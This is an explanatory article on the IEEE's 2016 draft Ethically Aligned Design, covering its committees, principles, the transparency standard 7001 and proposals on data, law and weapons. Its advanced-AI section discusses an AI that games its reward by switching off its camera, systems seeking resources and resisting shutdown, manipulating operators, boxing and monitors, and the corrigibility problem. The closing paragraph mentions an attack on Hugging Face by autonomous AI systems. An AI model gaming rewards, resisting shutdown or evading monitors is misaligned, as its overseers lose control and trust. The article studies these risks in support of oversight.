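# The IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, Version 1 (December 2016)

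## How the draft was made and what it was meant to do

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) is a 136-page draft on the ethics of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems (AI/AS). The IEEE, an association of engineers, published it on 13 December 2016 and asked the public to comment by the following March. More than a hundred people wrote it, in eight committees. Each committee listed the problems it saw in one field and proposed provisional answers. The fields ranged from personal data and jobs to autonomous weapons and superintelligence (machines far more capable than people). The draft was labeled "Version 1"; a second draft followed in 2017 and a First Edition in 2019.

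The committees wrote for "technologists", which they defined broadly as anyone involved in the research, design, manufacture or even "messaging" around AI/AS. Their stated mission was to see every technologist educated, trained and empowered to put ethical considerations first. More concretely, they aimed to supply the IEEE with ideas for technical standards. The subtitle names human wellbeing as the priority, and the executive summary proposes it as the metric for progress. The summary traces the idea to Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, roughly "flourishing", but calls wellbeing a society's highest virtue, whereas Aristotle called *eudaimonia* the highest good.

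### The IEEE and the Global Initiative

The IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries in 2016. One of its divisions, the IEEE Standards Association, writes technical standards, including 802.11 (Wi-Fi). In April 2016 IEEE announced that the Standards Association was starting a Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems, open to anyone. ("Artificial Intelligence" entered the name later that year.) Newman (2017), a senior director of the Standards Association, dates the first informal discussions to late 2015 in a set of slides titled *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*. According to Newman, the founders wanted to get past both fear and uncritical admiration of these technologies, and to show that ethical values would help innovation. In the draft itself,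 the committee on general principles wanted accountability and public education partly to reduce fear.

Raja Chatila, a roboticist who directed a robotics institute at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, chaired the Global Initiative. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister and part-time judge who taught AI law in Texas, was vice-chair. John Havens, a writer on technology and wellbeing who had worked in public relations, ran it day to day as executive director. They sat on an executive committee of fifteen, mostly academics, with a few people from companies such as Cisco, EMC and the chipmaker NXP.

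The Initiative ran under Industry Connections, a Standards Association programme in which people and organisations think through a new technology together before anyone drafts a standard. They can publish the results, and if they conclude that a standard would help, they can propose one. A separate working group then drafts it under the IEEE's formal rules. Industry Connections documents therefore carry the IEEE's name but have not gone through its procedure for standards.

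Alan Winfield, a professor at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory who co-chaired one of the committees, described the work two days after publication in a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design* (Winfield, 2016). Winfield wrote that most meetings took place by telephone and that the timetable was very demanding. The members met face to face in The Hague at the end of August, three and a half months before publication, where the IEEE had planned a first meeting at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Winfield credited Havens's energy for the result and was pleased with the mix of people, which included engineers, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists, and some diplomats and officials. Winfield estimated that about 40% of the group were women.

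The draft shows signs of haste. The copyright page still has the placeholder "Published Month 20xx" and an ISBN with x's for digits. It also names a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, while the footer of every page names one that forbids it.

### Eight committees and 59 issues

All eight chapters follow the same format. A committee states an "issue", sometimes as a question ("How can we ensure that AI/AS are transparent?") and sometimes as a complaint ("Lack of values-aware leadership"). It then gives some background, one or more "candidate recommendations", and usually a reading list. The members chose the word "candidate" to make clear that the recommendations were not final.

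| Committee | Issues | Members | Chair or co-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Principles | 4 | 16 | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Alan Winfield |
| Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems | 7 | 25 | AJung Moon, Francesca Rossi |
| Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design | 12 | 14 | Raja Chatila, Corinne Cath, Sarah Spiekermann |
| Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence | 4 | 6 | Malo Bourgon, Richard Mallah |
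| Personal Data and Individual Access Control | 8 | 21 | Michelle Finneran Dennedy, John Havens |
| Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems | 11 | 9 | Richard Mallah |
| Economics/Humanitarian Issues | 9 | 9 | Raj Madhavan |
| Law | 4 | 17 | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Derek Jinks |

The executive summary lists 59 issues. A later IEEE background note gives the number as "over eighty", but that figure counts issues and recommendations together. The committees varied widely in size, and some people held more than one role. Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, led the work on weapons and co-led the six-person committee on superintelligence. Firth-Butterfield co-chaired two committees and chaired the group that edited the drafts.

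Version 1 briefly describes the plans of four more committees that were already working on the next version. One planned to examine AI/AS using classical ethics, and hoped to include Buddhist and Confucian traditions as well as Western ones. Another covered mixed reality, the blending of physical and virtual surroundings. A third covered affective computing, meaning systems that sense, model or display emotion. The last, called EpicAI, would look at policymaking.

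### What the draft was not

IEEE calls Version 1 "a working reference tool", and its long disclaimers matter to anyone who wants to cite the text as an authority. IEEE says the document is not a code of conduct or a professional code of ethics, because engineers already have such codes. It also says the document is not a position, a policy statement or a formal report. The legal notice adds, in capitals, that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" and that readers get it "AS IS" and "WITH ALL FAULTS".

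According to the disclaimers in Version 1, committee members may not have reached final consensus on the content, and a name on the list shows only membership. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, for example, sat on the weapons committee, but that doesn't show that he or Microsoft endorsed the chapter on weapons. The Initiative described its method as "consensus-building", but that doesn't mean the members reached consensus. IEEE was less careful a year later in the background note, which presents Version 1 as the "go-to" resource for technologists and policymakers.

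The recommendations had no force of their own. They could gain some if an organisation adopted them, which the licence allowed, or if the IEEE turned them into standards, which it said it expected to do with parts of the text.

The Initiative had members from every continent but one, but it acknowledged in the disclaimers that most of them came from North America and Europe. All seventeen members of the law committee, for example, had affiliations in the United States, Britain or Switzerland. The exceptions on other committees included Edson Prestes, a professor in Brazil, and Hruy Tsegaye of iCog Labs, an AI company in Ethiopia. Tsegaye sat on the economics committee, which listed the shortage of members from developing nations as one of its nine issues. This imbalance is a real weakness in a text whose first principle recommends respect for cultural diversity.

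### The four general principles

The first committee's job was to state concerns that apply to every kind of AI/AS, including care robots, driverless cars, diagnostic software and chatbots. It settled on four principles.

The chapter calls the first principle "Human Benefit", while the executive summary calls it the principle of human rights. These ideas differ because a benefit to many people can outweigh a harm to a few, and rights are usually meant to prevent that trade. The committee wanted both "the highest ideals of human rights" and "the maximum benefit to humanity and the natural environment", but gave no rule for cases where they conflict. Its more specific demands are easier to work with. AI/AS should respect rights, freedoms, dignity and cultural diversity, and must be verifiably safe and secure for as long as they operate. If one of them causes harm, it must "always" be possible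 to find the root cause. To meet these demands, the committee recommended standards and regulatory bodies to oversee safety assurance and accident investigation, and a method for translating legal duties into technical terms.

Under the second principle, responsibility, the committee wanted manufacturers to be able to show why a system operates as it does, so that courts can decide who is to blame. It asked legislatures and courts to clarify liability during a system's development where possible. It also said that designers should consider the cultural norms of different user groups, and that if a technology is too new to have norms, insurers, police, lawyers, engineers and civil society should develop them together.

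The same principle contains the most concrete proposal in the chapter, a register of autonomous systems. An entry would record:

- the intended use
- the training data, if there is any
- sensors and real-world data sources
- algorithms
- process graphs
- model features, at various levels
- user interfaces
- actuators and other outputs
- the optimisation goal, loss function or reward function, that is, the quantity the system's builders set it to maximise or minimise

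The last field is probably the most interesting, because an investigator could compare it with the first to see whether the builders optimised for the system's stated purpose. But the proposal is only a single sentence and a list. "Producers/users" are to create the registration systems, and the committee left open who would keep the records, who could read them, which systems would have to be registered and how often the entry for a system that keeps learning would need revision. The committee also did not address the possibility that a company might be reluctant to hand over its algorithms and training data.

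The third principle, transparency, means that someone can discover how and why a system made a particular decision. The fourth, education and awareness, concerns misuse through hacking, "gaming" a system, or the exploitation of vulnerable users by unscrupulous manufacturers. The committee proposed teaching the public about these risks in a measured way, for instance through social media, and training police officers to hold workshops on safe AI, much as they already lecture on public safety in schools.

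### Transparency, from issue to standard

Of the four, only transparency went through the IEEE's entire process, so it shows what an "issue" could become.

The committee began by observing that people need transparency for different reasons. Users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing, or they will not trust it. Certifiers need to examine its processes before approving it. Accident investigators need to reconstruct the internal steps that led to a crash, and judges, juries, lawyers and expert witnesses then need evidence they can use. The wider public needs enough insight to have confidence in disruptive technologies such as driverless cars.

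The committee recommended new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency" because a single yes-or-no requirement cannot serve all five groups. It suggested that these standards might involve, for example, a why-did-you-do-that button on a household robot, or a secure record of sensor and internal data, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

The standards project that took up this recommendation is P7001, Transparency of Autonomous Systems. (The P marks an unfinished standard.) Version 1 already lists P7001 as approved, alongside projects on ethical design and data privacy, so the recommendation and the project developed together. Winfield co-chaired both the committee that made the recommendation and the Initiative's internal standards committee, which helped members prepare proposals, and went on to chair P7001, as Disruptive.Asia's *IEEE launches standards project to ensure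 transparency in autonomous systems* reported. This was an efficient way to get a standard written, but it is weaker evidence that the IEEE would act on a recommendation without such a champion.

The fullest account of how the standard works is *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a late draft. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and understandable to the recipient. This is a useful change from 2016, because an assessor can check whether somebody has handed over a particular kind of information more easily than whether one can "discover how and why" a system acted.

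For each of the five groups the draft has a scale from 0 (none) to 5. Level 1 is something a well-designed product of the time would have or could easily add, and the higher levels become steadily harder, up to some that were still research problems in 2021. These are the levels for two of the groups, in the shortened form for robots that Winfield and colleagues give:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
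|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
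| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Designers also supply tools to visualise the log |

Each level includes the ones below it for investigators but not for users, so a designer may offer users the simulation without the manual. A system meets a level if it demonstrably has the required feature.

Winfield and colleagues try the scales out on RoboTED, an imaginary talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection. RoboTED has a manual for parents (level 1 for users) and an online visual guide (level 2). It announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, which gives it level 1 for the general public. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has a toy-safety certificate and documents on how its makers validated it, for investigators because it has a data log, and for lawyers because its makers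 carried out an ethical risk assessment. RoboTED gets these five grades but no overall mark. Designers can also use the scales to specify in advance which levels a new product must reach, and to justify going no higher. Winfield and colleagues argue, for example, that level 3 for investigators is enough for an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner because it has few behaviours and does not learn.

The bar for compliance is very low. A system needs to reach only level 1 for one group, so a robot with a decent manual and nothing else would comply. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this and call it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant"; an accurate claim would include all of its grades. The standard does not replace the separate risk assessment needed to decide how high those grades should be.

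A harder problem is that a feature can be present and still be bad. A robot with a "why did you just do that?" function might make up a plausible reason after the fact. It would fail the definition, which requires honesty and a link to the real causes, but checking that the function exists would not reveal the failure. The working group had a similar worry, that any explanation is the system's own interpretation and may introduce errors that a raw log would not. It also asked whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what it does, and left the question open. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 demand that a root cause always be discoverable. Explanations can even do harm. The paper cites an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it.

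The finished standard is IEEE 7001-2021. The AI Standards Hub's entry for it (IEEE, 2022) gives the publication date as 4 March 2022 and says the text is free to read. Another catalogue gives 8 December 2021, presumably the date of approval. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the published version kept the five groups and the graded levels, and traces the work back to the Initiative of 2016. In mid-2026 the web store of the American standards body ANSI still listed the standard (IEEE, 2021) as active, without amendments or corrections.

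In 2021 the drafters hoped that 7001 would become an umbrella standard, with further standards numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on for fields such as vehicles and healthcare; *IEEE P7001* lists these as one sign of success. The IEEE has numbered its newer work on the subject separately. P8000.1, a method for grading the trustworthiness of AI systems, treats transparency as one property alongside accountability, privacy and fairness, and IEEE reports that its working group approved a first draft in April 2026. P2976, which the IEEE approved in November 2025, will set out the requirements an AI system must meet to be called explainable, and IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* distinguishes partial from full explainability.

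## Proposals on values, design practice, personal data, work and law

The values committee in IEEE's draft wanted autonomous systems to follow the norms of the people around them. Its method has three steps: identifying the norms of a particular community, building them into the system, and testing the result with people from that community.

### From norms to a tested machine

The committee worked with norms because a value such as privacy is hard to pin down, and it could not see what part of a program would correspond to one. A norm is an instruction to act in a defined way in a defined context, which is close to something an engineer can write. For example, "Knock before entering a patient's room" is a norm based on the value of privacy. The committee assumed that a community's norms, taken together, reflect its values, so a machine equipped with the whole network of norms would reflect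 them too. That seems roughly right for familiar situations, but people fall back on values when no norm applies, and the committee itself expected autonomous systems to meet situations their designers had not foreseen.

For the first step, laws are easy to find because they are written down, but researchers have to infer social and moral norms from behaviour, language and customs. These norms vary between communities and between tasks, so the committee gave up on a universal list and asked researchers from several disciplines to document many local norms.

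The second step is the least developed. Designers can work top-down, by programming rules that the system uses to judge its options, or bottom-up, by letting it learn what is acceptable somewhat as a child does. The committee did not choose either approach and recommended more research.

For the third step, the committee thought that giving machines norms compatible with people's could be a better goal than giving them similar ones. People may expect a machine to destroy itself if that would save someone from harm, which they would not ask of a colleague. Human norms about showing emotion also make little sense for a machine that has none. Testers should record where the two sets of norms ought to differ. They would then watch people use the system in a safe test area, such as Japan's Tokku zones, and measure approval and trust, both before release and throughout the system's life.

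Approval and trust are risky measures because a persuasive robot could score well on both. The committee knew this and cited research on people who trusted robots too much in emergency evacuations. It asked for a "correct" level of trust, which sometimes means less trust. It wanted systems to signal when their confidence drops and to stop users from operating them outside safe conditions.

The committee observed that there was no agreed method for certifying that a system follows human norms, and that with machine learning even the programmers cannot guarantee it. It recommended that systems be required to meet a minimum level of value alignment, which a third party can check, before they are deployed. Regulators would define this minimum together with users, developers and designers, but the committee did not suggest what it should contain.

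### The self-driving car

The committee called conflicts between norms "moral overload" and recommended giving priority to the values that the larger stakeholder groups share. In its example, a self-driving car should follow the priorities of its "target user population", even when these conflict with those of the designer, manufacturer or client.

Suppose that most buyers want the car to protect its occupants first, while the designer wants to give more weight to pedestrians. Under the committee's rule, the buyers' preference would prevail. But the method began with the community that a system affects, which for a car includes pedestrians who will never ride in it. The committee moved from that community to "larger stakeholder groups" and then to target users as if these were the same people. They nearly are for a care robot in a private home, but not for a car, where the outcome depends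 on which group is consulted.

The committee also called for special attention to vulnerable and under-represented groups. Adrian Colyer, who reviewed IEEE's draft on the blog *The Morning Paper* in March 2017, thought the majority rule seemed bound to produce discrimination against minorities, though he added that one could say the same of democracy. The call for special attention does not settle the car case either, because both the passenger and the wheelchair user at the crossing count as vulnerable. The committee extended the term to anyone who depends heavily on a system and gave riders in autonomous vehicles as an example.

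The committee suggested settling such conflicts with the Common Good Principle, citing the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, but it did not apply the principle to the car. It also told designers to write down the rationale for their priorities, to be open about conflicts, and to bring members of disadvantaged groups into the design process. These are sensible habits, but a team could follow them all and still side with the majority. A written rationale would at least let an outsider see that the team had put the buyers' preferences ahead of the pedestrians' safety.

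The third-party minimum looks like a better candidate. Regulators could set a minimum level of protection for everyone on the road and let users' preferences govern anything above it. But the committee did not connect the two ideas, and it again left pedestrians off its list of people who should help set the minimum.

### How companies build systems

The committee on design practice thought engineers often miss the ethical choices in technical decisions, partly because few engineering degrees require any ethics. It wanted ethics to be a core subject at university and in all advanced degrees, taught across departments and introduced early in school.

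Ethically Aligned Design proposed that companies have chief values officers, who would be senior marketers, ethicists or lawyers responsible for putting ethical design into practice. The idea came from Firth-Butterfield, the Initiative's vice-chair. The rest of the team would share that responsibility. The document said staff should be able to raise concerns as an ordinary part of the job, without having to become whistleblowers. It also said designers should listen to people who know the setting. An occupational therapist, for example, may know which sounds or shapes will work for a patient who has to live with a robot.

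The committee argued that values-based design would benefit companies financially. It predicted that this approach would set them apart from competitors and that companies would "quickly recognize" the need for it, but it gave no evidence. It also wanted companies to judge innovation by how well it serves people rather than by speed to market, but companies are hard to persuade of this if a competitor releases its product first.

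The proposals for outside checks therefore matter more. The committee wanted engineers to be required to document their systems' data flows, performance, limitations and risks, along with the ethical values behind the design and evidence that the systems comply with them. It also called for an independent, internationally coordinated body to check products against ethical criteria. It modelled this proposal on Andrew Tutt's paper "An FDA for Algorithms", whose title refers to the American agency that approves drugs before sale. One of the committee's examples was Jibo, a companion robot. Its makers promised that it would watch buyers' children, but no organisation could give it an independent seal of approval.

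Because software, unlike an approved drug, changes with every update, the committee wanted the body to follow products after release, including how they interact with other products. It did not propose who would set up the body. It also asked governments to fund research into how such reviews could work, so it evidently thought nobody knew yet.

The committee advised "extraordinary caution" with black-box components, meaning software whose workings its own users do not fully understand. It said engineers should assess the risks, keep records for tracing bad results, and look for indirect ways to validate what they cannot inspect. It named deep learning as a growing source of such components. Deep learning has since become the core of most AI products, so engineers can hardly treat it as an exception, and the advice on indirect validation is now more useful than the advice to be cautious.

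### Personal data and the algorithmic guardian

The data committee objected that personal data is worth more to companies than to the people it describes. It proposed treating the data as the individual's "sovereign asset", with legal protection everywhere. The committee defined personal data broadly, as anything one can reasonably link to an individual, which can include cookies and device identifiers.

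The word "asset" suggests property that its owner may sell, but the European tradition the committee cited in support is based on human dignity, which is not normally for sale. Some data also has no single owner. For example, a genetic test can reveal something about a whole family. The committee acknowledged that information can concern groups and that its own view was largely Western. In the same draft, IEEE's law committee left the question open and recommended discussing the pros and cons of data ownership.

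People readily share card transactions or step counts, but a company that combines them can reach conclusions that those people would never have agreed to reveal. The committee therefore wanted consent to be "conditional and dynamic", so that each new use of the data needs new consent and people can withdraw or "kill" their data. It weakened this proposal by adding that, as analysis becomes more autonomous, even the analysts may not know what conclusions a system is drawing, and informed consent may become too complex to ask for or give. So it also wanted companies to collect data only for exact purposes, and to promise not to use it for sensitive inferences or important decisions about eligibility. This is probably the soundest idea in the chapter, because it would protect people who never read a consent form.

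The most ambitious proposal is the algorithmic guardian, a personal AI that manages its owner's data. The negotiation between a guardian and an online service would go roughly like this:

1. The owner sets up one or more guardians, or several profiles within one, each with different data. The default profile gives out little or nothing unless the owner acts.
2. A service asks for some data that it requires and some that it merely recommends. A running app, say, might require the owner's age and recommend sharing location.
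3. The guardian compares the request with the profile. It can tell the owner how the new data could combine with data the owner has already shared, and it can bargain over conditions, including payment.
4. If the guardian withholds required data, the service may be unavailable. If it withholds only recommended data, the service may work less well: the running app opens, but it draws no map.
5. After a deal, the guardian tracks what the owner has agreed to, warns of unauthorised use, and can retract consent if the company breaks the conditions.

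In the second step, the company decides which data it requires. If it wants the location data, it can call that data required, and the owner is back to the "take it or leave it" arrangement that the committee wanted to replace. The guardian therefore probably won't work without the limits on collection. The committee also did not explain how a guardian would carry out the fifth step by detecting misuse inside a company's own servers. A program that manages all of a person's data would also attract thieves, and the committee conceded that any digital tool can be hacked.

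As evidence of demand, the committee cited a 2015 survey in which 93% of American adults said it was important to control who can get information about them. The survey does not show that they would do the work of setting up profiles.

### Jobs and developing nations

The economics committee thought that press coverage of automation alternated between predicting doom and utopia. It proposed an independent international clearing house to publish statistics and check claims about the effects of robots and AI on jobs and growth. It also wanted analysts to study how automation changes the tasks within a job, as well as count jobs, since a job can remain after most of its original tasks are gone.

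The committee said retraining should be open to every worker, employed or not, with special attention to the low-skilled, and that either employers or the state could provide it. It asked for "fallback strategies" for people who cannot retrain but named none. If technology is moving too fast for existing training, as the committee believed, helping these people is the hard part of the problem. The committee was also divided on regulation. It listed "AI policy may slow innovation" as an issue, but called the belief that regulation necessarily does so a false concern.

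For developing nations, Ethically Aligned Design recommended seats on every committee of the Initiative, scholarships and exchange programmes, support for local research, and taxes or donations to spread the wealth from autonomous systems. It was more specific about humanitarian data. Aid agencies can respond faster when they combine data sources, such as phone records in an Ebola outbreak, but doing so can accidentally expose vulnerable people. Many of those people are new to the internet and may not know what they are agreeing to. The committee asked when consent is "really ethical and effective" under such conditions and reported that practitioners had no settled answer.

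### Courts, compensation and convenience

The law committee was stricter with governments than with companies. It said governments should not use AI that cannot account for the law and facts behind a decision or risk score, and should not find a citizen guilty of fraud on statistics alone. Anyone subject to an automated decision should be able to appeal to a human and explain circumstances the system may have missed. Audit trails should record who entered the facts and which rules the system applied at each small step. Courts should be able to review every decision by a public authority, and the committee said AI should make court decisions "under no circumstances".

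The committee based that last ban on "the current abilities" of AI in 2016, so the case for the ban weakens as the technology improves. This would not happen if the committee had argued that only people have the authority to judge other people.

For harms by private systems, the committee suggested several measures and invited lawmakers to adopt any or all of them. These include identity tags for AI agents, compulsory insurance, and a payment scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Under the scheme, a victim would have to show an actual injury or loss and give reasonable proof that the AI caused it. The victim would get money faster and more easily than in court, but less of it, and manufacturers could budget for a known cost. This looks like a fair trade for small claims. But it could still be difficult to prove that an opaque system caused the harm, and the committee did not settle who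 would fund the scheme or whether a victim who accepted payment could still sue.

The committee also encouraged lawmakers to consider whether a public agency needs to test and approve new AI products before launch, which is a more cautious version of the drug-regulator idea.

The committee's strangest recommendation is that the law should require human oversight only when an AI's main purpose is to improve human performance or eliminate human error. It argued that if the main purpose is convenience, "like autonomous cars", oversight defeats the purpose. This is partly right, because a car is not very convenient if its passenger has to watch the road all the way. But an AI's purpose is a poor guide to its risk. The general principles committee had listed driverless car autopilots among safety-critical systems, and eliminating human error is a common argument for self-driving cars, so they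 fit both categories. The recommendation also conflicts with the one just before it, in which the committee suggested that if any person is liable for an AI's operation, it is most likely whoever oversees it, since an autonomous car without oversight has no such person.

### The right to an explanation

The values committee wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law due to take effect in 2018, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions based on their personal data. The committee quoted recital 71, which is part of the law's preamble. The preamble explains the law but is not binding by itself. The binding text, Article 22, gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation.

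Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, objected to this reading and listed the IEEE draft among the sources that had spread it. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. A credit agency can tell applicants in advance what kinds of data it considers, but it can explain why an applicant got her score, and how much each factor weighed, only after scoring her. Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR guarantees only the general kind of explanation, which they called a "right to be informed". Lawmakers had included a right to the specific kind in an earlier draft and seemed to have left it out on purpose. Wachter and colleagues added that even if recital 71 were binding, it would cover only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly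 significant effects.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the right is not "illusory", although no single provision carries that name. They pointed to Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

The Court of Justice ended much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a bad credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that, according to the Vienna court handling the case, showed very good credit standing.

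The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. According to the Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), telling people how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, calls this the Court's first judgment to recognise the right.

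The values committee was correct that the right exists, at least as the Court now reads the law, but it relied on the wrong passage and overstated the right's scope. The Court's judgment contradicts Wachter and colleagues' view on specific decisions. Their point about scope still holds, because the judgment concerns fully automated decisions with serious effects and may not cover decisions in which a person plays a real part.

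The committee had also warned that designing algorithms that produce explanations of their decisions was still a research problem, and noted that logic-based AI is easier to follow than machine learning. The Court's "what if" explanation avoids some of that difficulty. A lender can rerun the model that made the decision with a higher income or a different address, without understanding how the model works.

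## Proposals on advanced AI and autonomous weapons

Most of the draft deals with technology that existed in 2016, but the committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence wrote about systems that had not yet been built. It thought highly capable AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and that the outcome would be good only if the people building the AI deliberately worked to make it so.

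### Why capability makes mistakes worse

The committee first argues that designers can easily choose the wrong objective for an AI system or state it imprecisely. Its examples come from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that imagines a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. One trained in offices may be dangerous in a factory, and one that learns by experiment may try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. These are small accidents in a weak machine, but the same kinds of error do more damage in a system that acts with more autonomy in more places.

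The next step came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), who argued that sufficiently capable systems will probably seek resources and try to preserve themselves, whatever their goals are. Money and computing power help with almost any task, and a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. The committee accepted this as the default behaviour unless the objective explicitly discourages it. This is the more speculative step because it assumes a system that plans consistently towards a goal, and only experiments can show how far training produces such systems.

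Finally, the committee argued that safety is hard to add late in development. Natural selection produced brains by trial and error, and rebuilding a brain so that people could trust it with unchecked power would be very difficult. AI that developers produce by brute-force search could be just as hard to fix. The opposite extreme would be a perfectly rational and understandable system, and the committee expected real systems to fall somewhere in between.

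Its analogy was the programming language C. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte. Its designers could have stored the text's length at the start instead, but they chose the zero byte to save memory and keep the code elegant. A program that copies text until it reaches the zero may write past the space set aside for the copy, and an attacker can use this "buffer overflow" to take over the program. Decades later, buffer overflows were still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities, because so much code depended on the original choice.

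The analogy shows how early choices get locked in, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about them. C's designers had a known alternative, storing each string's length (though this helps only if the program checks it), whereas nobody in 2016 could identify a method for building very capable AI that was also easy to align with its operators' interests. The committee told teams to choose a development method that would produce such a system. The industry later built its most capable models using gradient descent, which the committee had listed as a form of hill climbing, the same kind of search as natural selection.

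Bostrom and Omohundro were unusual sources for an engineering body, and the chapter cites them alongside references on software bugs. In 2015, a year before the document was published, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared fear of evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and many researchers agreed with him. The citations are partly explained by the fact that Malo Bourgon, one of the two co-chairs, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that had produced several of the papers the chapter cites. The chapter is therefore evidence that IEEE was willing to include these ideas, but much weaker evidence that engineers in general had accepted them.

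### Five research goals and "safe by design"

The committee asked all AI research teams to pursue five goals:

1. Contribute to research on concrete safety problems, such as those that Amodei and colleagues described.
2. Make systems transparent, so that operators can follow their reasoning. Teams should understand a system well enough to be sure it will avoid the failures above, even after a sudden gain in capability or a move from a small test environment to the wider world.
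3. Build secure environments for testing potentially unsafe systems, including tools for "boxing" them, or confining them.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or other large changes.
5. Make systems corrigible, meaning that operators can shut them down or modify them, and that the systems help with this or at least do not resist.

The committee took the fifth goal from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who had tried to design an objective that makes a system accept its off switch. An objective that rewards finishing the task more than being shut down gives the system a reason to keep people away from the switch, and one that rewards shutdown more gives it a reason to get somebody to press it. Soares and colleagues tried making the two rewards exactly equal, but then the system has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into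 any new system it creates. They left the problem open, so the committee was asking teams to pursue a goal that Soares and colleagues had not managed to specify.

The committee also proposed a rule of thumb that potentially dangerous systems should be "safe by design", meaning that their safety precautions should turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes to plan. A system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, and fails to do so only because its actions are limited, is not safe by design. The committee still wanted boxes, tripwires, monitors and limits on action, but as fail-safes "rather than as a first line of defense". This rule is sensible because a capable system may find a way around any restriction. But to apply it, a team has to know what incentives its system has, which requires the understanding in the second goal.

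### Review boards, openness and the common good

The committee wanted organisations to set up review boards of impartial experts for projects that aim at very capable, autonomous AI, because researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work. A board would work with researchers from the start of a project and decide in advance which events trigger a special review, such as a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible. Fixing the triggers early is the best part of the proposal, because a team that has just had a spectacular result is badly placed to judge whether it is alarming. The committee left open whether a board could stop a project.

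Boards would consider moral as well as technical questions, including whether some AI systems might matter morally. The committee also wanted systems designed to lead to good outcomes even if the people running them are not especially virtuous.

The committee recommended full openness for safety research. It said staff who think their lab has fallen behind the best safety practice should be able to tell the wider research community "without fear of retribution". This goes further than the design-practice committee's plan for raising concerns at work. For other research, the committee thought teams should weigh the benefits of openness against the risks of disclosure. The chapter ends with Bostrom's common good principle, which says that superintelligence should be developed only for everyone's benefit and guided by widely shared ethical ideals. The values committee cited a different principle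 of the same name. Hardly anyone would object to Bostrom's principle, which is partly why it would not help a board choose between two projects.

### Outside review in late 2026

Ten years later, something like these boards exists. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors of its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

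Events have supported the committee's advice to involve reviewers from the start. Outside testers used to see mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

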